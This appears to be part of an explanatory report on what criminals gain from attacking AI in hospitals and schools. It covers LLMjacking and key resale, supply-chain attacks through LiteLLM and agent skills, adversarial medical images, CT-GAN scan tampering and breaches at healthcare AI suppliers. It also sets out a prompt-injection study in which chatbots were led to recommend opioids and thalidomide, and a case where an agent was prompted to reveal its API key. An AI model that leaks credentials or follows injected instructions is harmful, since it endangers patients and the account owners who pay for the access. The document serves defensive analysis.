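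The records are more complete for attacks that victims are bound to notice, such as extortion, than for fraud or poisoning. Suppose, as an invented example, that hospitals suffer 100 extortion attacks and 100 cases of covert tampering with AI templates. Every extortion victim notices, because there is a ransom note, and half of them go public. Only 10 tampering victims notice, and 2 of those go public. The public record would then contain 50 extortions and 2 cases of tampering, although the two crimes were equally common.

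Companies that sell protection may exaggerate the danger. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announced the company's November findings, presents the threat together with Google's own defence product. But Google also sells access to Gemini, so it has an opposing commercial reason to describe frontier models as resilient. Neither interest proves that a finding is wrong. Specific details that outsiders can check, such as the name of a compromised package, deserve more trust than general statements about a growing threat.

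Press reports add to the confusion between attacks on AI and attacks that use it. *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* (Kumari) describes a program that found and exploited software flaws without human help, and whose operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The AI belonged to the attacker and the targets were ordinary websites, but someone compiling a list from headlines might record this as an attack on AI used in education.

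Researchers can look for attacks directly instead of relying on victims to report them. A team at Google searched web pages for planted instructions aimed at AI systems, used Gemini to judge the intent of suspicious text, and checked the results by hand. Some of the attempts they found were harmless pranks. Fixed Intel reports that malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though none were particularly sophisticated. The search could miss instructions with unusual wording, and it did not show whether any AI system followed the ones it found. It also covered only public web pages, so it could not detect instructions in a hospital's referral letters or patient messages.

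## How do criminals make money from AI access and AI software?

Some criminals steal paid AI access and either use it themselves or sell it at a discount. Reselling is profitable because AI is expensive. This theft leaves clearer evidence than most attacks on AI, because the victim eventually gets a bill. Other criminals break into an organisation's computers through its AI software, then steal passwords and data to sell or hold to ransom. Almost any popular program could give them a way in, but AI tools are convenient because they often store the keys to other systems.

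### From leaked key to monthly subscription

*LLMjacking* means using or reselling someone else's paid access to AI models. Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term in May 2024 after watching intruders exploit a known flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. The intruders copied the login details for an account with a cloud company, which rents out computers and software over the internet. They then tried to use them to access the company's LLMs.

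Thieves also find keys that programmers sometimes accidentally publish when sharing code on GitHub. Password-stealing software now also reads the settings files of AI tools on developers' computers, which often store keys in plain text, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a group that ran a fake portal for LLM users and tricked visitors into pasting data that contained a working access token, a string that proves a user has already logged in. The token let the thieves skip both the password and the second login check.

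In another case, someone found an exposed control panel for an AI agent at the AI evaluator METR and prompted the agent to reveal its API key, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. The thief used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the usage would have cost about $600,000.

Krebs on Security (2024) describes an experiment by Permiso, a security company that had investigated several hijacked Amazon cloud accounts. None of the owners had fully recorded what people asked the models, so Permiso could not tell what the thieves were doing. It published one of its own keys on GitHub and recorded everything. Someone took the key within minutes and connected it to a sex-chat service. Over two days, the service's customers sent more than 75,000 requests, some involving child sexual abuse, and Permiso got a $3,500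 bill.

Amazon had noticed the exposed key, warned Permiso and restricted the account, but the restrictions did not at first cover Amazon's AI service, a gap it later closed. Amazon complained that the researchers had deliberately ignored basic precautions and had not acted on its warnings. That is a fair reason not to treat the experiment as typical, but a hospital where nobody reads the warnings could be similarly exposed.

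Before using or selling a key, thieves check what it can do. In Sysdig's first case, a program tested the stolen credentials against ten AI services without running any real prompts. The error messages showed which models the account could reach. Help Net Security reports that another group used requests too small to set off the victim's alarms. Many thieves also check whether the owner records prompts, and avoid the account if so. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes intruders who switched the recording off.

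The victim doesn't have to use AI. In several break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2026, the intruders turned on the victim's AI services, which had been off. A hospital that rents cloud computers only to store backups could therefore receive a large bill for AI.

Resellers usually put a *reverse proxy* between the customer and the model. This is a server that forwards the customer's request with a stolen key and passes back the answer. The customer never sees the key, so they cannot copy it and stop paying. When a victim cancels one key, the reseller can switch to another.

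Google calls these services "LLM Mixers" and has seen one group break into companies while another runs the resale. A service named Jet Night charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, according to Help Net Security, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Someone supplying it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night told its customers about several outages, which probably happened because victims had found the thefts and cancelled their keys.

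LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, mentions sellers who promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks a customer's account. This guarantee depends on the seller's honesty, and Sysdig found that scams were common in this market.

### How large the bill can get

Sysdig's first report put the possible cost to a victim at more than $46,000 a day. This was a worst-case calculation, based on the price of Claude 2, an LLM from Anthropic, and the usage limits on Amazon's cloud. AI companies charge by the *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Sysdig assumed that a thief would use the full 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens:

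500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080

The average gives equal weight to *input*, the text sent to the model, and *output*, the text it writes. Output costs three times as much as input. Few thieves would hit every limit all day, so the figure was the maximum loss under 2024 conditions rather than a typical one. Four months later, Sysdig raised it to more than $100,000 a day for newer, more expensive models.

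By 2026, some real bills had reached that level. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google's finding that charges in some incidents exceeded $100,000 in one day and that totals at some organisations reached $1 million. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but it quotes Google as saying only that one group "quickly" ran up $100,000. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Google's comparison, which refers to hours.

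The number of requests is a poor measure of how much the victim loses. Jet Night's supplier cost the victim about $2 per request, whereas Permiso paid less than 5 cents. More expensive models would explain some of this gap. Long requests, such as those a coding agent makes when it reads a whole program, could explain much of the rest.

Sysdig points out that a thief can use up an account's limits, so the owner may lose access to the model as well as money. If the hospital assistant ran on the stolen key, it might stop drafting replies until staff replaced the key or the limit reset.

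The Mandiant cases were in financial services, retail, technology and transport, so they are not direct evidence about hospitals, schools or governments. But public institutions rent the same cloud services, and a thief who only wants AI access has little reason to care who pays for it.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Thieves can use an LLM without a key if an organisation runs an openly published model on its own server and leaves that server reachable from the internet without a password. Hospitals that keep their models on local machines for privacy could make this mistake.

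In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) report that decoy servers of this kind, set up by the security company Pillar, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or about 970 a day. Cohen and Fogel describe a three-part supply chain. Automated programs searched the internet for unprotected AI servers. Computers linked to a website called silver.inc then tested which models the servers offered and how good the answers were. Silver.inc sold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40 to 60%, and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

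The searching and the selling may not be the work of one group. The tests usually came two to eight hours after a public scan, which would fit either a single organised business or, as Cohen and Fogel acknowledge, a seller who reads the results of public search engines for internet-connected machines. The 35,000 sessions were also not all silver.inc's work. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from what appeared to be a separate attacker looking for servers that connect LLMs to files, databases and other tools.

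It is also unclear where silver.inc got most of the access it sold. An unprotected server running a free model cannot provide access to a commercial one, so the site may have relied more on stolen keys, or on exposed chatbots that passed requests to a paid model at the owner's expense. Cohen and Fogel traced the site to the alias "Hecker", partly because that name appeared in a greeting on its administration page, but this does not identify the person behind it.

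Pillar presents Bizarre Bazaar as the first LLMjacking campaign with both a commercial marketplace and a known operator. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as a marketplace. Sysdig had found a shop selling access a year earlier, and Microsoft had already named alleged resellers in its lawsuit over Storm-2139. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, treats Bizarre Bazaar as confirmation of Sysdig's prediction that the trade would become commercial, but her account summarises Pillar's research and is not a separate investigation.

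### What a reseller can earn

The best published figures for a reseller of AI access come from Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025). Sysdig found a proxy whose operator charged $30 for 30 days' access. The proxy's own statistics showed 132,651 requests and about 2.2 billion tokens over about 4.6 days. They listed the cost of this usage as $21,868, with every token priced as input. Output tokens cost more, so Sysdig used the average of the input and output prices and estimated the cost at $49,596.

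Sysdig's figure is probably too high. The totals average about 16,700 tokens per request, or roughly 12,000 words. Chatbots rarely write replies of even half that length, but chat software commonly sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message. Most of the tokens were therefore probably input, and the true cost was probably closer to $22,000 than to $50,000. The lower figure still comes to about $4,800 a day, or $143,000 over 30 days.

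Each subscriber paid $1 a day, so an operator who paid list prices would have needed about 4,800 subscribers to cover the cost of the AI. The statistics showed 18 people using the proxy at the time, but not how many subscribers it had. The next table uses three invented numbers: 500 subscribers, $2,000 a month for stolen keys and $1,000 a month for servers. The subscription price and the AI usage come from Sysdig's data.

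| Over 30 days | Operator with stolen keys | Operator who pays for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| AI usage at list price | $0 | $143,000 |
| Stolen keys | $2,000 | $0 |
| Servers | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Result | $12,000 profit | $129,000 loss |

The reseller in this example keeps 80% of sales as profit, but the margin depends heavily on how long each key lasts. If victims cancelled keys so quickly that the reseller had to spend seven times as much on replacements, the profit would disappear.

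Victims lose more than the reseller gains. With 500 subscribers, the operator would take in about 10 cents for each dollar of AI that the victims pay for. At silver.inc's advertised discounts, the seller would receive 40 to 60 cents on the dollar. LB.ua reports discounts of up to 97%, which would leave the seller with as little as 3 cents. Jet Night would have needed more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to bring in the nearly $1 million that one victim lost.

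Google saw someone supplying Jet Night with stolen keys, which is stronger evidence against the service than its low price. Google infers from the price that Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys, but a reseller could also offer low prices in other ways. Google's own report from May 2026 describes programs that combine several accounts so that users can share the cost, and others that automatically open accounts to exploit free trials.

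Google reported in September 2026 that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account on criminal forums had more than doubled during the year, according to Biometric Update. The numbers of buyers and sellers had both increased. Demand has probably grown faster than supply, since prices rose even though more people were selling.

Another possible explanation is that sellers were advertising better accounts. ITmedia reports that demand was concentrated on commercial LLMs such as Claude and Gemini and on coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. In Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google, says that criminals will pay well for a company's account but not for a private one. If company accounts made up a larger share of the advertisements, the average price would rise even if the price of each type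 stayed the same. Advertised prices may also differ from what buyers pay.

Collier adds that Google saw only a few cases of LLMjacking at the start of 2026 and now sees an organised trade. Higher prices would give thieves more reason to look for keys, and the search is also getting easier. Biometric Update describes a criminal who used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. The agents collected thousands of login details and worked around technical problems without human help.

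### Why people buy stolen access

Many buyers just want to use AI for less money. According to LB.ua, the most advanced ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month. Heavy use through an API can cost much more. When Sysdig examined stolen access in 2024, about 95% of the prompts involved role-play, most of it sexual. One user asked for help getting a perfect score on a puzzle.

These samples probably make the buyers look more harmless than they are. Sysdig and Permiso could read prompts only from people who had not checked whether the account was recording them, and a professional criminal would be more likely to check. The research is good evidence that hobbyists use stolen access, but it provides little evidence about how many spies or extortionists do.

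Other buyers want to hide who they are, or to get around sanctions or an AI company's ban. The company sees the victim's account rather than the buyer's, so an investigation starts with the victim. Sysdig also found prompts from a student at a university in Russia, where sanctions had cut off legal access to some services. The student was working on a degree project about a chatbot for timetables and grades.

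State-linked groups have also shown interest in hidden access. Google's May report describes one suspected Chinese group that tried to use a program that automatically opens and cancels premium accounts, and another that combined accounts from several AI companies. Neither example involves a stolen key, but both show why a spy might buy one, since blocking a single account would do little to stop someone who can switch to another within minutes.

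Some intruders steal computing power instead of access to a commercial model. Large models need expensive chips, which an intruder can rent through a company's cloud account. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that suspected Chinese spies installed an openly published model inside cloud systems they had already broken into. This let them avoid sending requests to an outside AI company, which might have noticed what they were doing.

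ITmedia describes a more elaborate case in which an intruder entered an organisation's Google Cloud account using a GitHub token that a developer had exposed by mistake. The intruder switched on Google's AI service, started powerful machines, and asked for a higher limit on the number of AI chips. They also ran an AI system that looked up answers in the victim's data, so the organisation lost control of its information as well as paying for the intruder's AI.

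### AI software as a way in

An organisation that protects its AI account can still lose its passwords through a program it trusts. The TeamPCP campaign of March 2026 was a supply-chain attack through security and AI software.

TeamPCP started with Trivy, a free program that scans software for security flaws. Companies often run such scanners automatically in their *build environment*, the machines that turn programmers' code into a finished product. Those machines need passwords and keys to fetch code and send the result to the cloud. A tampered scanner can copy those passwords and keys while appearing to work normally. The group also claimed to have compromised software from Checkmarx, another company that checks code for flaws.

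TeamPCP then got into LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to several companies' LLMs. According to Google, the group got into these projects through tampered software packages and malicious *pull requests* (proposed changes to a shared program). It added a password-stealing program Google calls SANDCLOCK, and collected keys for Amazon's cloud and access tokens for GitHub.

TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by working with extortion groups. Some of these groups use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and others threaten to publish stolen data. TeamPCP can leave the threats to these groups, much as key thieves can leave the selling to LLM Mixers.

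Google says that Mandiant responded to numerous cases, but not how much the groups earned or how many organisations they harmed. Any count would have to separate organisations that installed a tampered program, which may have lost nothing, from those whose passwords TeamPCP obtained and from the probably smaller number that faced extortion.

LiteLLM was a particularly useful target because it is a gateway to several AI companies and needs a key for each. Google warns that the theft could have exposed many AI keys, which thieves could use for LLMjacking. Google also suggests that intruders could use a victim's internal AI tools to find sensitive documents faster, but its account of TeamPCP includes no example of this.

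Criminals have used LiteLLM in other ways. Help Net Security describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. In the case ITmedia reported, the intruder installed LiteLLM on the victim's cloud account and opened it to the internet. LiteLLM makes it easy to manage several AI models, as a hospital might, and also to share stolen access to them.

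The theft of tokens from Drift in August 2025 also relied on an AI product's connections to other software. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. To save those conversations, it held tokens that gave it access to the companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. Thieves obtained the tokens, copied records from hundreds of companies, and searched the records for more passwords and keys. They did not need to trick the chat agent, because the tokens already gave them access. The hospital assistant would need similar tokens for its appointment book and email.

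Users of AI agents may install malicious software themselves. Google reports that hidden code in malicious OpenClaw skills could run commands, download more malicious software or steal files. A badly written skill can expose passwords to thieves even if its author meant no harm.

OpenClaw now uses VirusTotal, a file-checking service, to scan every skill in its public marketplace. The scan examines what the code does, and the marketplace then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it. This should stop many crude attacks, but it doesn't protect people who install skills from other websites. Google doesn't say how many victims malicious skills have had or how much criminals have earned from them.

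Intruders can also misuse an AI tool that the victim installed safely. In Google's cryptocurrency cases from November 2026, for example, altered settings files could make a coding assistant install a backdoor, a hidden way back into the computer. A developer may use the assistant every day without looking at those files. If the security team removed the backdoor but left the settings unchanged, the assistant could install it again.

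The same kind of file can therefore help both a key thief, who reads it to find an API key, and an intruder, who changes it to keep access to the computer. A program that looks only for suspicious software might miss both, because the file belongs to a legitimate tool.

### Comparing the two businesses

| | Reselling AI access | Breaking in through AI software |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the criminal | Low per key, but the reseller must keep replacing keys | Higher at the start, then very low for each extra victim |
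| Scale | One key can serve many customers until the victim cancels it | One tampered program can reach everyone who installs it |
| Income | Subscriptions of about $30 to $60 a month in two known cases | Extortion or resale of stolen credentials, with no published total for TeamPCP |
| Main harm | Bills of up to $1 million, and possible loss of AI service | Stolen passwords and records, and possibly locked systems |
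| Usual warning | A sudden rise in usage or charges | Sometimes none until an extortionist makes contact |

Reselling access is easier to start than tampering with a popular program. In the payoff formula, the cost of each attempt is very low, and the criminal may get the key for free through a programmer's mistake. Tampering takes more skill and can fail completely if someone notices the change before release. But if it succeeds, the software's normal update system delivers the attack to many organisations at no further cost to the criminal.

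For a hospital, tampered AI software is probably more dangerous than stolen AI access. A thief with a stolen key can run up a large bill, but the hospital can cancel the key and set a spending limit, although the hospital's own assistant may also stop working if the thief reaches that limit. Passwords stolen by a tampered program keep working after the hospital removes it, so staff have to find and replace every password and key the program could have read. If they miss one, an extortionist may still be able to reach patient records.

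The two businesses can also overlap in a single break-in. In the LLMjacking cases Help Net Security describes, some intruders searched databases for administrator passwords and sensitive information. Others created extra accounts so they could return, and disguised one account as an internal tool for reducing bills. If a hospital finds unexplained AI charges and only cancels the stolen key, the intruder may still have access.

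## What do attackers stand to gain from hospital AI?

Attackers could use a hospital's AI to get money or drugs, or to harm a patient, but the best-documented cases involve stolen records. Criminals have repeatedly broken into companies that sell AI to hospitals and insurers, copied patients' files, and in some cases demanded money. Billing fraud is also common, though there is little evidence that fraudsters use sophisticated methods to fool AI models. The evidence that attackers could obtain drugs or harm a chosen person comes from experiments and invented scenarios.

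### Extortion over records and halted care

Lena Health, a Houston company, sells an AI service that coordinates patients' care. In December 2025, a hacker copied patients' names, medical record numbers and recordings of phone calls in which they discussed their health. The HIPAA Journal's *Starr Insurance Discloses Ransomware Attack*, which also covers this case, puts the number of patients at up to 3,651. The hacker used a software flaw for which Lena Health had not installed the available fix in time.

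An extortion group called FulcrumSec claimed responsibility for the attack on Lena Health. According to *AI "digital helper" Lena Health breach*, the group told the news site DataBreaches.Net that it targets "AI-driven" startups, especially those that serve vulnerable people and store their data carelessly. If that is true, the group chose Lena Health partly because it sold AI. But extortionists have a reason to present themselves as punishing bad companies, and the same flaw could have let them into a company with no AI.

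Xsolis sells AI that helps hospitals and insurers review whether care is necessary. Thieves got into its systems through a phishing attack in January 2026. The Mayo Clinic, an Xsolis customer, learned of the breach only on 23 April, according to TechTarget's *Healthcare AI platform Xsolis suffers data breach impacting 1.4M individuals*. No known ransomware group had claimed the theft when SecurityWeek published *Xsolis Data Breach Affects 1.4 Million Individuals*. Xsolis may have paid a ransom, or the thieves may have wanted the data for something else.

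Other suppliers have had similar losses. Hughes's *AI-powered insurance platform breach impacts 3.1M individuals* reports that an intruder copied files from HCIactive over several days. ThaiCERT's *CareCloud Discloses Data Breach Affecting 345,000 People After AWS-Hosted System Attack* (2026) describes a theft from a company that stores data for more than 45,000 healthcare providers. Insightin Health suffered a ransomware attack and warned more than 142,000 people, according to Comparitech's *Insightin Health warns 142,000+ people of data breach* (2026). DataBreaches.Net attributes Serviceaide's loss to an unsecured database, so there may have been no break-in.

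| Supplier | What it sells | How the data got out | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCIactive | AI-powered insurance administration | An intruder copied files in July 2025 | 3.1 million |
| Xsolis | AI for reviewing care and payments | Phishing | 1,396,519 |
| Serviceaide | AI-powered healthcare software | Unsecured database | 483,000 |
| CareCloud | Health records and AI software | Intruders entered systems in Amazon's cloud | About 345,000 |
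| Insightin Health | AI platform for health insurers | Ransomware | More than 142,000 |
| Lena Health | AI care coordination | Unpatched flaw | Up to 3,651 |

These accounts describe stolen or exposed files, but no stolen or altered models. The thefts still count as attacks on AI systems because a deployed system includes its data and suppliers. However, the thieves wanted the data that the AI companies stored. One supplier may hold records from many hospitals, and an AI product can also create new material to steal, such as Lena Health's call recordings.

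AI note-taking tools create similar material, although the best-known leak was an accident. In 2024, a note-taking program joined an online meeting of doctors at an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation (Bettelheim, 2026, *Health care's emerging risk*). The program belonged to a doctor who no longer worked at the hospital, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *AI scribes and privacy risks*. A thief who controlled such a tool could have collected the same information.

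The sums that extortionists demand can be fairly small. Someone using the name Kazu asked for $200,000, or about 16 cents a file, after claiming to have taken 1.24 million files from Doctor Alliance, which provides automated billing, according to HealthExec's *$200K ransom demanded of Doctor Alliance* (2025). This kind of extortion requires only a copy of the data. Kazu also claimed a theft from a New Zealand patient portal and gave the company behind it 48 hours to pay. Security Magazine reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had changed or destroyed data.

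Extortionists can also lock a hospital's systems. Locking only the AI assistant would give them little leverage over a hospital like UW Health, where doctors ignored most of the assistant's drafts. Locking the patient records would be far more serious. Locking the assistant will give extortionists more leverage as hospitals let it handle work, such as booking, that staff can no longer easily take back.

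### Billing and insurance fraud

American hospitals and doctors want insurers to pay as much as possible, while insurers want to pay as little as possible. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, argues that this conflict gives people inside the system a reason to fool medical models. A doctor describes each visit with billing codes, and the insurer checks those codes for fraud with software that increasingly uses machine learning, so the doctor writes the input to a model that helps decide the doctor's own income. An attacker may therefore be someone at the hospital trying to fool the insurer's AI.

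Many doctors already shape these inputs. *Upcoding*, or billing for a more expensive service than the one performed, is fraud. Other cases are less clear. The Endocrine Society, an association of hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay. It suggested billing for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code would be true, but the doctor would have picked the combination insurers were most likely to pay for.

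Finlayson and colleagues expect fraudsters to adopt more technical methods as insurers demand more proof. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a model classifies a photograph of it as cancerous. A dishonest dermatologist could send a photograph of another patient's mole. If the insurer began checking that the mole was the patient's, the dermatologist could send the right photograph with changes too small for a person to see. Borderline moles would be the safest choice, because experts often disagree about them. Sometimes just rotating the photograph changes a model's classification, and the dermatologist could do this by turning the camera.

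An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that the invisible changes would work. For *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three models, one each to detect collapsed lungs, skin cancer and eye damage from diabetes. The models were right 88% to 95% of the time on unaltered images. Changes calculated from a model's internal numbers cut its accuracy to zero. When the researchers instead calculated the changes on a separately trained model of the same design, as an outsider might have to, accuracy fell to 15.1% for collapsed lungs, 37.9% for skin cancer and 0.01% for eye damage.

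Insurers could cheat too. If the rules made an insurer pay for eye surgery whenever a model found diabetic damage, the insurer could alter the images showing the mildest damage so that the model missed it, and pay for fewer operations. A drug company could alter scans taken after treatment to make its drug appear to work.

All of these image frauds are hypothetical. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues had found no advanced attacks of this kind in health care. They estimated total medical fraud at $250 billion, which suggests the size of the incentive but doesn't measure how often anyone fools a model. A Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison had performed more than 3,000 unnecessary operations without needing to trick any AI. Upcoding is real, and it becomes an attack on AI if the biller is trying to get past an insurer's model, but a false code on a claim doesn't show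 whether the biller was trying to do that.

### Obtaining drugs

Insurers also use models to decide whether to pay for opioids. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs the drug but expects the model to reject the claim. In their illustration, which uses an invented risk model, the doctor changes "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence". The patient's risk score falls from high to low, though the medical meaning hardly changes. A doctor might do this out of concern for the patient, but a dishonest one could sell the prescriptions.

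Lee and colleagues tested something closer to the hospital assistant. Their 216 simulated conversations covered 12 medical scenarios. In five, the injected text promoted red ginseng, a herbal remedy, for problems such as diabetes and cancer. In four, it promoted oxycodone, an opioid, for complaints such as coughs and toothache. In one, it promoted another opioid that was dangerous to combine with the patient's antidepressant, and in two, it promoted drugs that can harm a fetus. On each of three models, they ran every scenario three times with the injected text and three times without it.

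Each conversation had six steps. At the third, when the patient asked for treatment, a program added the attacker's text to the message. Some of the text used details of the patient's case to make a poor treatment sound sensible. For the most dangerous treatments, the text cited invented studies or guidelines. The researchers judged the model's recommendation at the fourth step and checked at the sixth whether the bad advice had persisted.

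The overall rates of unsafe advice were 94.4% with injection and 3.7% without, but the models differed.

| Model | Unsafe advice after injection | Advice still affected at the sixth step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reports that the bad advice lasted in more than 80% of cases for all three models, but the true figure for Claude 3 Haiku was 39%. The research paper gives success rates of 91.7% for extremely harmful advice and 93.3% for the next level down, but its list of scenarios implies that these two figures are swapped.

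The attack produced an opioid recommendation in 33 of 36 oxycodone conversations, but only 18 still contained one by the sixth step. At that step, 10 of the 36 oxycodone conversations without an injection also contained mildly inappropriate advice, so the models could suggest opioids too readily even without an attack.

The researchers ran the thalidomide test in October 2025 on three larger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This time, code in the patient's browser added hidden instructions to the first message. The attack worked in all five attempts on each of GPT-5 and Gemini, and in four of five on Claude. Without the injection, none of the models recommended the drug. In the one failure, Claude began to follow the instructions and then corrected itself. Five attempts per model are too few to show that Claude was safer than the other two.

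To carry out this attack, someone must change the patient's message before it reaches the model. The author of a malicious browser extension could do this, as could someone who had compromised a plug-in or other software that passes messages along. A patient could also edit their own message to get the chatbot to recommend oxycodone, but they would still have to convince a doctor to prescribe it unless the hospital lets its assistant approve refills.

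The ginseng results suggest a more practical way to profit. The owner of a popular browser extension could promote a product to every user who asks a chatbot for medical advice. The injected text succeeded in all 45 ginseng conversations, and the advice lasted in 41 of them.

The companies behind all six models have since released newer ones, which could do better or worse.

### Harming or discrediting a person

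An attacker who wants to hurt a particular patient could tamper with a medical scan. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) added fake tumours to CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) of lungs and removed real ones. They trained a program made of two competing networks, one to produce fake tissue and the other to detect it, until the fakes were convincing. To alter a scan, the program cut out a small cube, erased the middle, and filled it with a tumour or healthy tissue that matched the surroundings.

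Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, then read 80 scans without knowing about the tampering. The program had added cancer to 30 of the scans and removed it from another 30. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and missed it in 94% of those whose tumours the program had removed. After learning about the attack, they read another 20 scans and were still wrong about 60% of the added cancers and 87% of the removed ones.

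The researchers also tested an AI model for lung cancer screening and reported that it was wrong about every altered scan. The error rates in their patient-by-patient results are slightly lower. The AI still found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans from which the program had tried to remove it, and the radiologists missed 90% of these cases rather than 94%.

AI was mainly the tool in this experiment, but it was also a target when the screening model read the altered scans. A simpler program that pasted in ready-made tumours did much worse. The one radiologist who checked its output identified all ten fakes.

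In 2019, with one hospital's permission, the researchers also ran a realistic test of whether an attacker could reach the scans. They entered the radiology department at night after cleaners opened the doors, and connected a small device between the scanner and the network in 30 seconds. The device could intercept the scans because they were not encrypted. The team scanned only a medical dummy, so no patient was at risk.

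Mirsky and colleagues suggest that an attacker could give a political candidate a false cancer diagnosis. Further tests might expose it, but the fear could be enough to make the candidate withdraw. Hiding a real tumour could kill someone by delaying treatment. A patient could also add a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan to claim on an insurance policy.

An attacker who only wants to embarrass a politician could more easily steal and publish the politician's real medical records. The attacker wouldn't need to forge a tumour or gain access to the scanner, and anyone who checked the records would find them genuine.

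Criminals could also use altered scans for extortion. Mirsky and colleagues describe a criminal who changes a few scans and demands money to reveal which ones. The radiologists in their experiment took about 10 minutes per scan, so a hospital with 10,000 suspect scans would need nearly 1,700 hours to reread them all. Even then, it might not find the fakes, since the radiologists missed so many even after being warned. Untouched backup copies would help much more. A scanner can also add a digital signature that reveals later changes to an image, though in 2019 the researchers had never seen a hospital use this feature.

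### Is ordinary ransomware the greater danger?

For now, ordinary ransomware and data theft probably endanger patients more than attacks that manipulate medical AI. Cognetryx, a technology supplier, counts 710 large healthcare data breaches reported to the US regulator in 2025, affecting more than 61.5 million people. It also reports that health care suffered 22% of that year's ransomware attacks, more than any other sector. Ransomware can shut down systems that staff need to treat patients, whereas most of the attacks on models described above have harmed only simulated patients.

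The largest thefts, which were bigger than any in the table of AI suppliers, also came from companies that the reports do not describe as selling AI. Comparitech's *Data breach at Episource leaks patient's private medical info* reports 5.4 million victims of a ransomware attack on a medical software company. TechRadar's *More than 9.5 million patients affected by Aesto Health breach* (2026) covers a breach at a company that helps healthcare organisations manage and move their records.

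Some of the numbers come from criminals, who may exaggerate. The group LeakNet claimed 12 million victims in a breach of New York City's public hospitals, which serve just over one million patients a year, according to Paubox's *LeakNet claims 12 million affected in NYC hospital breach*. Old records could explain part of the gap. When it reported on Insightin Health, Comparitech was tracking 32 ransomware claims against healthcare businesses in 2026 and had confirmation of only two.

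The comparison is also unfair in one way, because staff are bound to notice ransomware but might assume an altered dose or scan was a medical mistake.

The danger from manipulated AI could also grow as hospitals give it more to do. Bettelheim reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28% of organisations already used AI agents and another 44% were testing them. Experts warned that an outsider could use injected prompts to make an agent look up sensitive information and move between clinical systems. In the same survey, 72% of health industry leaders said AI tools or agents were in use without the IT department's formal approval. The survey was done for Imprivata, a digital security company, which has an interest in making the problem look urgent.

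Even so, a hospital with a limited budget should probably deal with ordinary break-ins first. The thefts at Lena Health and Xsolis began with an unpatched flaw and a phishing attack, which hospitals have to guard against whether or not they use AI. Limiting how much patient data each AI supplier receives, and how long it keeps it, would also reduce what a thief could take.

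## What do attackers want from the systems schools use?

Extortionists want pupils' records, which they usually steal from the companies that sell software to schools. Some pupils want better marks or more privacy, so they try to fool the software that grades or watches them. This is closer to an attack on AI itself, but the extortionists have done far more damage.

### Extortion over pupils' records

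PowerSchool sells software that North American schools use to store grades, attendance and personal details. *Unmasking EdTech's Surveillance Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Nhando, 2026) reports that a thief copied more than 62 million student records and nearly 10 million teacher records from the software in December 2024. The records included medical conditions, disciplinary histories and, for millions of children, Social Security numbers, which Americans need for jobs and loans.

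The thief, Matthew Lane, was a 19-year-old student who later received a four-year prison sentence. The U.S. Attorney's Office's charging document, *United States of America v. Matthew D. Lane* (2025), first describes an earlier extortion, in which Lane threatened in April 2024 to publish a telecommunications company's stolen customer data unless it paid $200,000. The demand puzzled the company because, months earlier, a message from the same account had advised it not to pay, on the grounds that several copies of the data were already circulating. Lane lowered the demand to $75,000, then told an accomplice that they needed to hack another company that would pay.

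In September, he entered PowerSchool's network with a contractor's login and took one customer's data. In December, he rented a server in Ukraine and copied many more customers' records onto it the next day. On 28 December, PowerSchool received a demand for 30 bitcoin, then worth about $2.85 million.

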